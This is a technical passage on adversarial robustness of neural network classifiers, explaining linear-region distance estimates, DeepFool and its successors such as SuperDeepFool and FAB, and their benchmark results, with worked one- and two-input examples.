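Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein prove the central result in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. In the notation used here:

- If d̂(x) ≤ r(x), the estimate equals the true distance d(x).
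- If d̂(x) > r(x), the true distance is at least r(x), and the estimate may be too large or too small.

Every point within distance r(x) of x lies in the linear region, so the network agrees there with the linear classifier Vx + a. By Hölder's inequality, that classifier has no tie at a distance less than d̂(x) from x.

If d̂(x) ≤ r(x), the network, like the linear classifier, has no tie closer than d̂(x). The projected point x + δ* is exactly d̂(x) away, so it lies in the region and the network has a tie there too. The boundary is therefore at distance d̂(x). If d̂(x) > r(x), the network still has no tie within r(x), which proves the lower bound, but the linear classifier no longer describes the network beyond that distance.

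There is also a useful intermediate case. The projected point can lie inside the region even when it is farther away than the nearest edge, because that edge may be in another direction. The network then really does have a tie at the projected point, so the estimate is an upper bound. It may not be exact, since a neighbouring region could contain a closer boundary point. Together with the region radius, this gives

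$$r(x) < d(x) \le \hat d(x).$$

Checking the upper bound takes one forward pass on the projected point, to see whether its on/off pattern matches the one at x. If the patterns match, both points are in the same linear region, and because that region is convex, it contains the whole straight path between them.

### Examples with one input

Functions of a single input show each kind of error. Take two classes with the score gap

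$$F(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The gap is 3 for negative x, has slope −1 between 0 and 1, and has slope −5 beyond 1. It reaches zero at x = 1.4, which is the only boundary point.

At x = 0.5 the gap is 2.5 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is 2.5. The true distance is 0.9, because the gap starts falling five times faster at x = 1. At x = 1.2 the gap is 1 and the slope is 5, so the estimate is 0.2. This is exact, because the nearest edge of the linear region, at x = 1, is also 0.2 away. At x = −1 both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, but the boundary is 2.4 away.

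The opposite error occurs if the slope becomes gentler on the way to the boundary. With

$$F(x) = 3 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),$$

the gap at x = 0.25 is 2 and falls with slope 4, so the estimate is 0.5. The slope drops to 1 at x = 0.5, and the gap does not reach zero until x = 1.5. The true distance is 1.25, two and a half times the estimate.

For the intermediate case, take F(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(−x), which has boundary points at 1 and −0.2. From x = 0.1, the one-step move goes right to 1, a boundary point in the same linear region, so the estimate is 0.9. But the boundary point at −0.2, across the region's edge at 0, is only 0.3 away.

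| Score gap | x | Estimate | Region radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x−1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x−1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x−1) | −1 | infinite | 1 | 2.4 |
| 3 − 4 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x−0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 − ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(−x) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The region radius never exceeds the true distance in any row, even where the estimate is infinite.

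With one input, the true distance is the gap divided by the average slope between x and the boundary, while the estimate divides by the slope at x. In the first function, the average slope from 0.5 to 1.4 is 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8, but the slope at 0.5 is 1. Nothing measured at x can reveal this difference. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere inside a region, so adding a second-order term to the Taylor expansion doesn't change the estimate.

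### How small the regions are

In ordinarily trained networks, the nearest edge of the linear region is usually far closer than the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and measured the L2 region radius at all 10,000 test images. The median radius was 0.0006, the largest was 0.0091, and no two images shared a region.

For comparison, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein bounded the average L2 distance to the decision boundary in their own ordinarily trained MNIST networks. The average was between 0.34 and 0.98 with one hidden layer, and between 0.13 and 0.70 with ten. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the median radius is about 200 times smaller than the lowest of these figures.

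The radius shrinks as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in a randomly initialized network with n neurons, the average distance to the nearest edge is at least a constant divided by n. When they trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training. For 1,024 neurons, that range is 0.0004 to 0.0015, which fits Lee and colleagues' median. Within a single network, the distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

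The number of regions a straight line crosses also grows with the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image, and found about one per neuron before training and a similar number afterwards. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which is exponential in depth, but a path to the boundary can still cross many region edges.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein measured how often the exactness condition is met. In their ordinarily trained fully connected networks, it gave the exact distance for at most 1.12% of test images, and for only 0.02% on MNIST. In their convolutional networks, the share was 0.00% on all three image sets.

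A region with a small radius can still extend far in some directions. Zhang and Wu searched the regions around 1,000 MNIST test images for the point most likely to belong to each class. The farthest of these points was on average 26 units from the image in one network and 24 in another. Pixels were scaled from −1 to 1, so no two images can be more than 56 units apart. The regions must therefore be very narrow in some directions and very long in others. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four ways of training a network on a toy problem with two inputs and reports that the ordinary classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones.

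Long regions can contain several classes. The regions that Zhang and Wu searched contained 1.1 classes on average in the first network and 8.8 in the second, and the two networks differed only in the learning rate used to train them. They note that this contradicts a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick that two points in one region are unlikely to get different labels. A region can therefore contain part of the decision boundary even when the region's nearest edge is much closer to x, so the intermediate case can occur for the one-step estimate.

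The estimate can still be good when the exactness condition fails. The condition fails as soon as one unit might switch, but in a network with thousands of units, one switch may hardly change the slope. Zhang and Wu compared the gradient of the gap between the top two logits at each test image with the same gradient in nearby regions, and found that they pointed in similar directions. However, they sampled only up to 0.2 units away and only in directions parallel to the local decision boundary, and they cite work in which the similarity falls quickly as networks get deeper. The estimate's accuracy beyond its own region therefore has to be measured.

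### What training does to the edges

The edges move during training. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found that edges tend to move away from the training points. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that late in training they also gather near the decision boundary. This helps the one-step estimate by making the gradient more stable around x, but hurts it by putting more of the bends at the far end of the path, as in the first one-input example, where the slope changes shortly before the boundary.

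In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) extend this to larger models. They counted how many units switch within a small neighbourhood of a data point while training image classifiers and small language models. The count fell late in training as resistance to attacks rose. They attribute the fall to massive activations, a handful of hidden values far larger than the rest. A very large value feeding into a unit can push the unit's incoming value z_j far from zero, which increases |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖.

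To test this, they set the largest activations to zero. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four raised the average number of units that switched within the neighbourhood from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random ones left it at 11.6. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%, but that drop is harder to interpret because the change also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%. Even in the unaltered model, about a dozen units switched, so an exactness condition that requires no switches would still fail.

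### Training that enlarges regions

Since the region radius has a formula, training can increase it directly. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein add a penalty to the usual training loss for each training image:

$$\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\hat d(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

The first term penalizes a region edge closer than γ_B, and the second penalizes an estimated decision boundary closer than γ_D. For a misclassified image, d̂ counts as negative, so the penalty pushes the image towards the correct side of the boundary. In practice, each term is an average over several of the nearest planes, which moves more planes per update and speeds up training.

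The table gives the share of test images for which they could then compute the exact L2 distance. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Test images | Hidden layers | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| German traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 99.97% |
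| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% |

Test error in these networks rose by at most 1.5 percentage points, and it fell in two of them. The method barely worked on convolutional networks, where the share never rose above 0.09%.

The low figures for MNIST are partly due to the robustness of its classifiers. In the network with one hidden layer, the penalty brought the average guaranteed distance from a single region to 0.22, but the decision boundary was between 0.69 and 1.69 away. On the traffic signs, the boundary was 0.69 away on average and the regions reached that far. The exactness condition compares these two distances, so it is hard to meet when the boundary is far away, even if the regions are large.

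When Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein dropped the region term and only pushed the decision boundary away, the lower bounds on the boundary distance always got worse, while the upper bounds showed no consistent change. On Fashion-MNIST with ten hidden layers, dropping the term reduced the lower bound from 0.68 to 0.13 and the upper bound from 1.18 to 1.15. These lower bounds came from a separate verification method, which also works better when few units can switch. The method in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* searches outward from x one region at a time, so it has fewer regions to cross when they are large.

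Exact distances can also be used to evaluate attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein had them for nearly all 12,630 traffic signs and used them to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small label-changing perturbations. Its perturbations were at least 10% longer than the exact distance for 18.5% of the images, and 235% longer in the worst case. The attack also took almost ten times as long to run as their method.

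Lee and colleagues enlarged regions for another purpose. Explanations of a network's decisions often rely on its input gradient, and they wanted that gradient to stay the same when the input changes slightly. Their penalty avoids the ratio in the radius formula, which is hard to optimize. Scaling a unit's incoming weights and bias up, and its outgoing weights down to match, leaves the network's output unchanged, so they can ask for |z_j| to be at least 1 and then make the gradient small:

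$$\|\nabla z_j\|_2^2 + C\,\max(0,\,1-|z_j|).$$

The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, training with this objective raised the median radius from 0.0006 to 0.0092 at the same 98% accuracy, and to 0.0297 at 97%. In the 97% network, some regions were large enough to contain visually similar digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7. Even a radius of 0.03 is small compared with the boundary distances that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein found on the same digits.

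Enlarging regions can also create one where the gradient is zero, as the same penalty did in the center of a two-input example. The one-step estimate is infinite everywhere in such a region, as it is at x = −1 in the first one-input example.

### Smooth activations and attention layers

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and generally have no regions where they are exactly affine, so the exactness condition does not apply to them. The estimate is still good near the boundary if the gradient there is not zero, and its relative error shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance. But it becomes exact only as the distance approaches zero, whereas in a ReLU network it is exact once the point is close enough to the boundary.

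Replacing each ReLU(x) in the first one-input example with the smooth function ln(1 + e^{10x})/10, which approximates it closely, makes the estimate at x = 1.2 inexact. The estimate is now 0.210, about 6% larger than the true distance of 0.199. At x = −1, the gradient is now tiny instead of zero, so the estimate is about 66,000 instead of infinite, while the true distance is still 2.4.

Zhang and Wu call defining linear regions for smooth activations an open problem. One option is to approximate the activation function with a piecewise linear one, but the results above would then apply only to the approximation, not to the network itself. Another is to define a region as the set where each neuron is linear to within some tolerance. Such a set need not be convex, so checking that the projected point lies in the region would no longer guarantee that the path to it does too.

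The argument does not apply to transformers with attention layers, even when every activation function is a ReLU. An attention layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, applies a softmax to the products, and multiplies the result by a third linear function. This computation is not affine, even when the set of active ReLU units is fixed. Layer normalization is not affine either, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Batch normalization is not a problem, since after training it only scales and shifts by fixed amounts. The theory of massive activations given by Fahradyan and colleagues also leaves out attention and normalization layers.

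The one-step estimate is just as easy to compute for a transformer, but the region radius is no longer guaranteed. For every hidden unit, z_j is a curved function of the input, so |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖ is only a first-order estimate of the distance at which the unit switches.

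## DeepFool, which repeats the estimate until the label changes

The move given by the one-step estimate may not reach the boundary, so DeepFool runs the classifier at the new point and, if the label has not changed, repeats the estimate and moves again from there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it to measure the robustness of networks too large for an exact solver.

### The algorithm step by step

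Let x₀ be the input and c the class that the network predicts there.

1. At the current point x_i, compute the logits and their input gradients.
2. For every rival class k, compute the gap F_k(x_i), its gradient and the ratio F_k(x_i)/‖∇F_k(x_i)‖₂.
3. Choose the rival with the smallest ratio. Its linearized boundary is the nearest one to x_i.
4. Move onto that linearized boundary:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{F_k(x_i)}{\|\nabla F_k(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla F_k(x_i).$$

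5. If the network still predicts c at x_{i+1}, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.
6. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

Each gap is always between a rival and the original class c, but the chosen rival can change from one move to the next. For other norms, steps 3 and 4 use the dual norm and the matching shortest change from the linear case.

DeepFool uses the factor of 1.02 because the moves often converge to a point on the boundary itself, where two classes tie, and the extra 2% carries the input across. The factor also makes every DeepFool distance 2% longer than the path the algorithm found, so the worked examples below leave it out.

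Each move needs a gradient for every class under consideration. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) notes that the official code considers only the ten highest-scoring classes by default. The code also adds 0.0001 to the gap for numerical stability, which can make a move too long when the gap is tiny.

### Newton's method with more unknowns than equations

Newton's method solves F(x) = 0 for a single unknown by repeating x_{i+1} = x_i − F(x_i)/F′(x_i). An image classifier with two classes also gives one such equation, but the equation is underdetermined because it has thousands of unknowns, one per pixel value. Setting the linear approximation of F to zero gives a plane of solutions, and DeepFool takes the one nearest to the current point. This version of Newton's method is called the normal flow method, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Walker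 and Watson for its convergence analysis.

Newton's method usually reaches a root in very few steps, but not necessarily the nearest root. DeepFool is similarly fast, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

A short argument shows when the moves converge to some boundary point. Suppose that there are two classes, that the gradient of F changes by at most β per unit of distance, and that its norm is at least ζ everywhere near x₀. Let s_i be the length of move i. A move brings the linear approximation to zero, so any gap that remains is the error of that approximation, which is at most βs_i²/2. The next move divides the remaining gap by a gradient norm of at least ζ, so

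$$s_{i+1} \le \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\,s_i^2.$$

If the first move is shorter than 2ζ/β, every later move is shorter than the one before. For example, if the first move is half of 2ζ/β, the next three are at most 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 of 2ζ/β. The remaining gap goes to zero, so the points converge to a point on the boundary. The total length of the moves is at most s₀/(1 − q), where q = βs₀/(2ζ), so the assumptions about the gradient only have to hold within that distance of x₀.

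The inequality comes from a proof by Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*. Their theorem's condition, a radius below (ζ/β)², does not match the one used in their proof, but the inequality leads directly to the limit of 2ζ/β. They point out that convergence to the boundary does not show that the change meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest change must.

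In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the edges of linear regions, so no finite β exists for a path that crosses one. On the other hand, a move that stays within one region lands exactly on the boundary with the chosen rival. The one-input functions from the ReLU case show what repetition can and cannot fix:

- With the gap 3 − 4 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x−0.5) and a start at 0.25, the first move of 0.5 falls short. At 0.75 the gap is 0.75 and the slope is 1, so a second move of 0.75 ends on the boundary. The total is 1.25, which is the true distance.
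- With the gap 3 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x−1) and a start at 0.5, the first move of 2.5 goes far past the boundary, which is 0.9 away. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns 2.5.
- From x = −1 in the same function, the gradient is zero and DeepFool can't move at all.

Repetition therefore corrects a first move that was too short. If the first move was too long, DeepFool keeps the error.

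### A parabola from two starting points

With two inputs, a move can also go in the wrong direction. Take a classifier with the score gap

$$F(x,y) = y - x^2,$$

which assigns one class above the parabola y = x² and the other class below it. The gradient is (−2x, 1). Its norm is never less than 1 and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the moves converge if the first one is shorter than 1.

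At the starting point (1, 3), F = 2 and the gradient is (−2, 1), with norm √5, so the one-step estimate is 2/√5 = 0.894. The move ends at (1.8, 2.6), where F = −0.64. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops after one move. The path crosses the parabola after 0.713, which is the gradient-line distance. The true distance to the parabola is 0.702, and the nearest point is (1.673, 2.799).

**From (2, 0).** This point is below the parabola, so the gap in favour of its class is x² − y = 4. The gradient norm is √17 and the one-step estimate is 0.970. This time the move falls short, and DeepFool continues:

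| Move | Length | New point | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | (1.059, 0.235) | 0.886 |
| 2 | 0.378 | (0.717, 0.397) | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.067 | (0.662, 0.435) | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.002 | (0.660, 0.436) | 0.000002 |

The gap x² − y curves upwards, so it always lies above its linear approximation and every move falls short of the parabola. In exact arithmetic, these moves alone would never change the label. The 2% overshoot carries the input across the parabola after the third move. Without it, the moves converge to a point 1.409 from the start, while the nearest boundary point, (0.835, 0.697), is 1.358 away.

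| Start | One-step estimate | DeepFool | Gradient line | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.702 |
| (2, 0) | 0.970 | 1.409 | 1.450 | 1.358 |

DeepFool overestimates the distance in both cases. From (1, 3), its direction is nearly right, and almost all of the error comes from landing beyond the boundary. From (2, 0), it ends on the boundary, but not at the nearest point. Its estimate there is still more accurate than the gradient line's, because DeepFool corrects its direction after each move.

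### What the original experiments found

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool in 2016 and tested it on six networks. For each test image, they divided the L2 norm of the change by the norm of the image, then averaged the results. The table compares DeepFool with the two main methods of the time: an optimization method by Szegedy and colleagues, and the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step.

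| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy's method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not tested | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not tested | 0.047 |

DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. On LeNet for MNIST, it took 110 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while Szegedy's method took more than four seconds. On GoogLeNet, a change with about 0.2% of the image's norm was enough to change the label.

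The comparison with the fast gradient sign method favored DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all the images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed. DeepFool's changes were also 4% to 23% smaller than those from Szegedy's method, which was a stronger competitor. This made it reasonable to believe that DeepFool's changes were close to the smallest possible. However, nobody had exact distances for networks of this size, and beating the other methods of 2016 was not evidence that no smaller change existed.

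### How much longer than necessary

Later attacks found much shorter changes than DeepFool did. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared DeepFool directly with SuperDeepFool, which adds a correction step. The table gives the median L2 distance they found with each method and, in brackets, the average number of gradient computations per image. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

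| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 1.7 |
| Robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 3.9 |

SuperDeepFool's distances are also upper bounds, so DeepFool's medians exceed the true ones by at least these ratios. On the MNIST network, another attack found a median of 1.26, and DeepFool failed to change the label for 6.6% of the images. The exact ratio for the CIFAR-10 network is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists DeepFool's distance on that architecture as 0.19 instead of 0.26. Even so, DeepFool's changes were about twice as long as SuperDeepFool's.

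DeepFool overestimates some distances by a larger factor than others, so it may rank networks incorrectly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers. DeepFool's estimate of the median distance was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it, which made the pooled network appear more than twice as robust. SuperDeepFool's estimate rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned in 2016 that imprecise attacks lead to wrong conclusions about robustness, and their warning about the fast gradient sign method turned out to apply to DeepFool too.

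For the shortest change, the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient at the point where it ends is 1. As a further test, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured this cosine for each method's change on three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 DeepFool's change ran almost parallel to the surface that it was supposed to cross at a right angle. Some of this may be because the gradient was measured where DeepFool ends, which is past the boundary, and the gradient may have turned between the boundary and that point. But the large contrast with LeNet suggests that an assumption that worked on the small networks of the 1990s fails on deeper ones.

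### Landing past the boundary and losing track of the start

Both errors from the parabola occur in real networks. The error at (1, 3), landing past the boundary, is easy to measure because a minimal change would stop working if it were any shorter. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened DeepFool's changes on a ResNet-18, and the share of fooled images fell sharply only when the changes were down to about 90% of their original length.

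The obvious repair is a line search, which moves back along the change to find where the label switches. It needs no gradients, only a few runs of the classifier. They added one to both methods on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Training | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, network 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
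| Adversarial, network 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial, network 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search removed between 30% and 72% of DeepFool's excess over the best result in each row. It helped least on the ordinarily trained network, where most of the excess must have come from the direction.

The direction goes wrong because DeepFool minimizes the length of each move from the current point x_i to a linearized boundary, rather than the total distance from x₀. After the first move, x₀ is used only to determine the original label. If the gradient turns along the way, the total change keeps the sideways parts of the early moves, even though they no longer help to close the gap. A line search can't remove them, because it only shortens the change without changing its direction.

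### How SuperDeepFool corrects the direction

SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the label changes, which gives a point x. It then replaces x with

$$x_0 + \frac{(x-x_0)\cdot\nabla F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla F(x).$$

This correction keeps only the part of the total change x − x₀ that is parallel to the gradient at x. It treats the boundary as a plane through x and moves to the point on that plane nearest to x₀. The correction never lengthens the change, and it does not alter the true shortest change, which is already parallel to the gradient at its endpoint. If the corrected point has the original label again, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool from there and repeats the correction. Otherwise it stops, and a line search shortens the final change.

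On the parabola, DeepFool gave a distance of 1.409 from (2, 0). If each run continues to the boundary, one correction and a second run reduce the distance to 1.368, and another round reduces it to 1.359, compared with a true distance of 1.358. From (1, 3), the corrected point still has the wrong label, so the method stops after one correction with a distance of 0.878, barely better than before. But the direction is now almost exactly right, and the line search reduces the distance to 0.7025, compared with a true distance of 0.7024.

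Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of combining DeepFool moves with corrections. On CIFAR-10, plain DeepFool had a median distance of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool move with one correction gave 0.13, and three moves per correction gave 0.11. Running DeepFool until the label changed before each correction gave 0.10, the best result. Repeating the correction three times after each move was slightly worse than doing it once. They speculate that repeated corrections undo progress towards the boundary.

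### How FAB stays close to the start

Croce and Hein addressed the same problem earlier with FAB, their fast adaptive boundary attack. At each point x_i, FAB linearizes the boundary as DeepFool does, but it then finds two points on the resulting plane: P(x_i), the nearest to the current point, and P(x₀), the nearest to the original input. The next point is a mixture of the two,

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x_0).$$

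With α = 0, this would be a DeepFool move. On the parabola, after the first move from (2, 0), the point on the linearized boundary nearest to the current position is (0.717, 0.397), which is 1.343 from the start. The point on the same line nearest to the start is (0.798, 0.568), at a distance of 1.330.

Using P(x₀) alone would be risky because the linear approximation is made at x_i and may be inaccurate as far away as P(x₀). FAB therefore sets α from the distances of x_i and x₀ to the plane. The closer x_i is to the plane, the smaller α is, and it never exceeds 0.1.

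FAB also continues after the label changes. It moves 10% of the way back towards x₀ and starts again from there, so it follows the boundary to points ever closer to x₀. Each step towards the boundary overshoots slightly, as in DeepFool. A three-step search between x₀ and the best point found then removes most of the remaining excess distance. Croce and Hein also restart the procedure from random points near x₀, which can lead it to a different part of the boundary.

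Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five limits on the size of the L2 change for each. On average, 56.1% of images stayed correctly classified under DeepFool, 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts and 35.6% under FAB with a hundred, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. Across the 30 combinations of network and limit, DeepFool left accuracy as much as 91 percentage points higher than the best attack did, while the largest gap for FAB with a hundred restarts was 1.6 points. When Croce and Hein added FAB's components to DeepFool one by one, each improved the result.

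FAB takes more computation because it needs three passes through the network per move and doesn't stop at the first success. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who developed SuperDeepFool, FAB's median distance on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 0.10 with 900 gradient computations, while SuperDeepFool's was 0.09 with 37. On the robust MNIST network, FAB's median was 3.34, more than twice SuperDeepFool's. No method performed best in every test.

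### DeepFool's place in AttackBench

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the networks, settings and competing attacks for their own tests. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) instead tested 102 implementations of published attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

For each image, let d* be the shortest distance that any of the attacks found, and let D be the largest d* among all the images. An attack that finds a distance d then scores

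$$\frac{\sum \max(0,\,D-d)}{\sum (D-d^*)},$$

summed over the images that the network classifies correctly. The score is 100% if the attack matches the best known distance on every image. An image contributes nothing if the attack needs a distance of D or more.

On CIFAR-10 with L2 changes, DeepFool scored 40.6%, averaged over five networks, which put it among the five worst attacks. The best attack, DDN, scored 92.9%. With L-infinity changes, DeepFool scored 46.8% and the best attack 97.6%. A second implementation of DeepFool scored lower in L2, at 32.3%, and changed the label for 84.9% of the images, compared with 98.6% for the first.

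The average hides large differences between networks:

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 96.9% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 86.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 95.6% |

FAB fixes most of DeepFool's weakness on four of these networks, but both attacks fail on the one with a k-winners-take-all layer. This layer keeps only its largest values and sets the others to zero, so the logits jump whenever the set of kept values changes. DeepFool changed the label of every image on that network, but its perturbations were so much larger than necessary that they earned almost no credit. The best attack there scored 95.8%, so the task itself was not hard.

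DeepFool and FAB both set the length of each step by dividing the gap by the gradient norm. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top attacks normalize or project the gradient, so its size does not determine how far they move. The ratio itself is therefore probably the problem on the k-winners-take-all network, although the benchmark did not test that explanation separately.

The ranking also does not account for speed. On the undefended network, DeepFool's original implementation used 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image out of the 2,000 allowed, while DDN used all 2,000. DeepFool's low score means that its distances are poor measurements of robustness, but it can still be a quick way to get a misclassified image.

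Attacks never underestimate the distance, so running several and keeping the shortest change found for each image is even better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) choose such combinations under a fixed computing budget. They run some attacks for only 100 to 200 passes instead of 1,000, because longer runs rarely shorten the change.

### Variants and uses in 2025 and 2026

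More recently, Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried four modifications to DeepFool's moves on two ImageNet classifiers. Two borrow from neural network training. One adds a fraction of the previous move to the current one, and the other uses running averages of past gradients, as the Adam optimizer does. Both tended to cross the boundary in fewer moves than DeepFool but to change the image more. On small images with a ResNet-50, the Adam version's average change was 4.7 times as long as DeepFool's.

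The other two modifications together reduced the average size of the change by 8% to 37%, depending on the network and the images. One divides every move by 1.3, which makes it less likely to land far past the boundary. On the parabola, the shortened moves from (1, 3) converge to a boundary point at a distance of 0.712, whereas the full first move gave 0.894. The other searches along the last move after the label has changed. This search needs no further gradients, but it took about 39 extra runs of the classifier per image, and the combined method took 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the original. Neither modification turns the change back towards the shortest path from x₀ to the boundary.

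*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) also shortens the moves when it uses DeepFool to attack a detector of false signals in vehicle networks. The attack caps the gradient values, since gradients in recurrent networks can become extremely large, and multiplies each move by a scaling factor. *MiniFool* (2025) still aims to change the label with a small perturbation, but departs further from DeepFool by using a numerical minimizer, which takes more computation than many other attacks.

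DeepFool can also be used for defence. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a method that uses DeepFool to attack an image already identified as adversarial. If the original attack made only a small change, the image lies just past the boundary with its correct class, so crossing the nearest boundary often restores the right label. DeepFool's change doesn't need to be the shortest possible, as long as it moves the image into the right class.

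## The one-step estimate checked against computed boundary points

Testing the one-step estimate requires a separate measurement of the distance to the boundary for many inputs. Comparing attacks is not enough, because it only shows which search finds the shortest change, and the estimate involves no search. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) measured these distances for one network. The estimated distance was usually far too short, but following the direction of the step usually led to a boundary point nearly as close as the nearest one.

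### The network

The classifier separates ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs are wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its average colours and contrasts at different scales. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary kept the 200 most significant of the 4,096 coefficients in a full description, partly because a search for the nearest boundary point is more likely to succeed with fewer inputs.

The network has 12 hidden layers, which narrow from 700 units to 40, and about 1.65 million weights. Each unit applies the error function erf(z/σ), which rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Training also sets each layer's σ, which controls how steep the rise is. Because erf is smooth, the network has no linear regions, and the exactness condition for ReLU networks does not apply.

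The network classified 84.05% of the test images correctly, which is modest for a two-class problem. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that more coefficients or extra training points could raise accuracy to nearly 95%.

### How they found the nearest boundary points

If p is the softmax probability of one of the two classes, the nearest boundary point is the solution of

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x}-x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

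The problem is non-convex, so a solver may miss the nearest point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used three optimization packages and a homotopy method of their own, which solves an easy version of the problem first and then changes it step by step into the real one. They explain the method in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019):

1. Change the biases of the last layer just enough to make the two classes tie at x, so that x is itself a boundary point. Also adjust σ in each layer to keep the gradients from vanishing or exploding.
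2. Move these parameters back to their original values in at most about ten steps. After each step, search for the boundary point nearest to x, starting from the previous answer.

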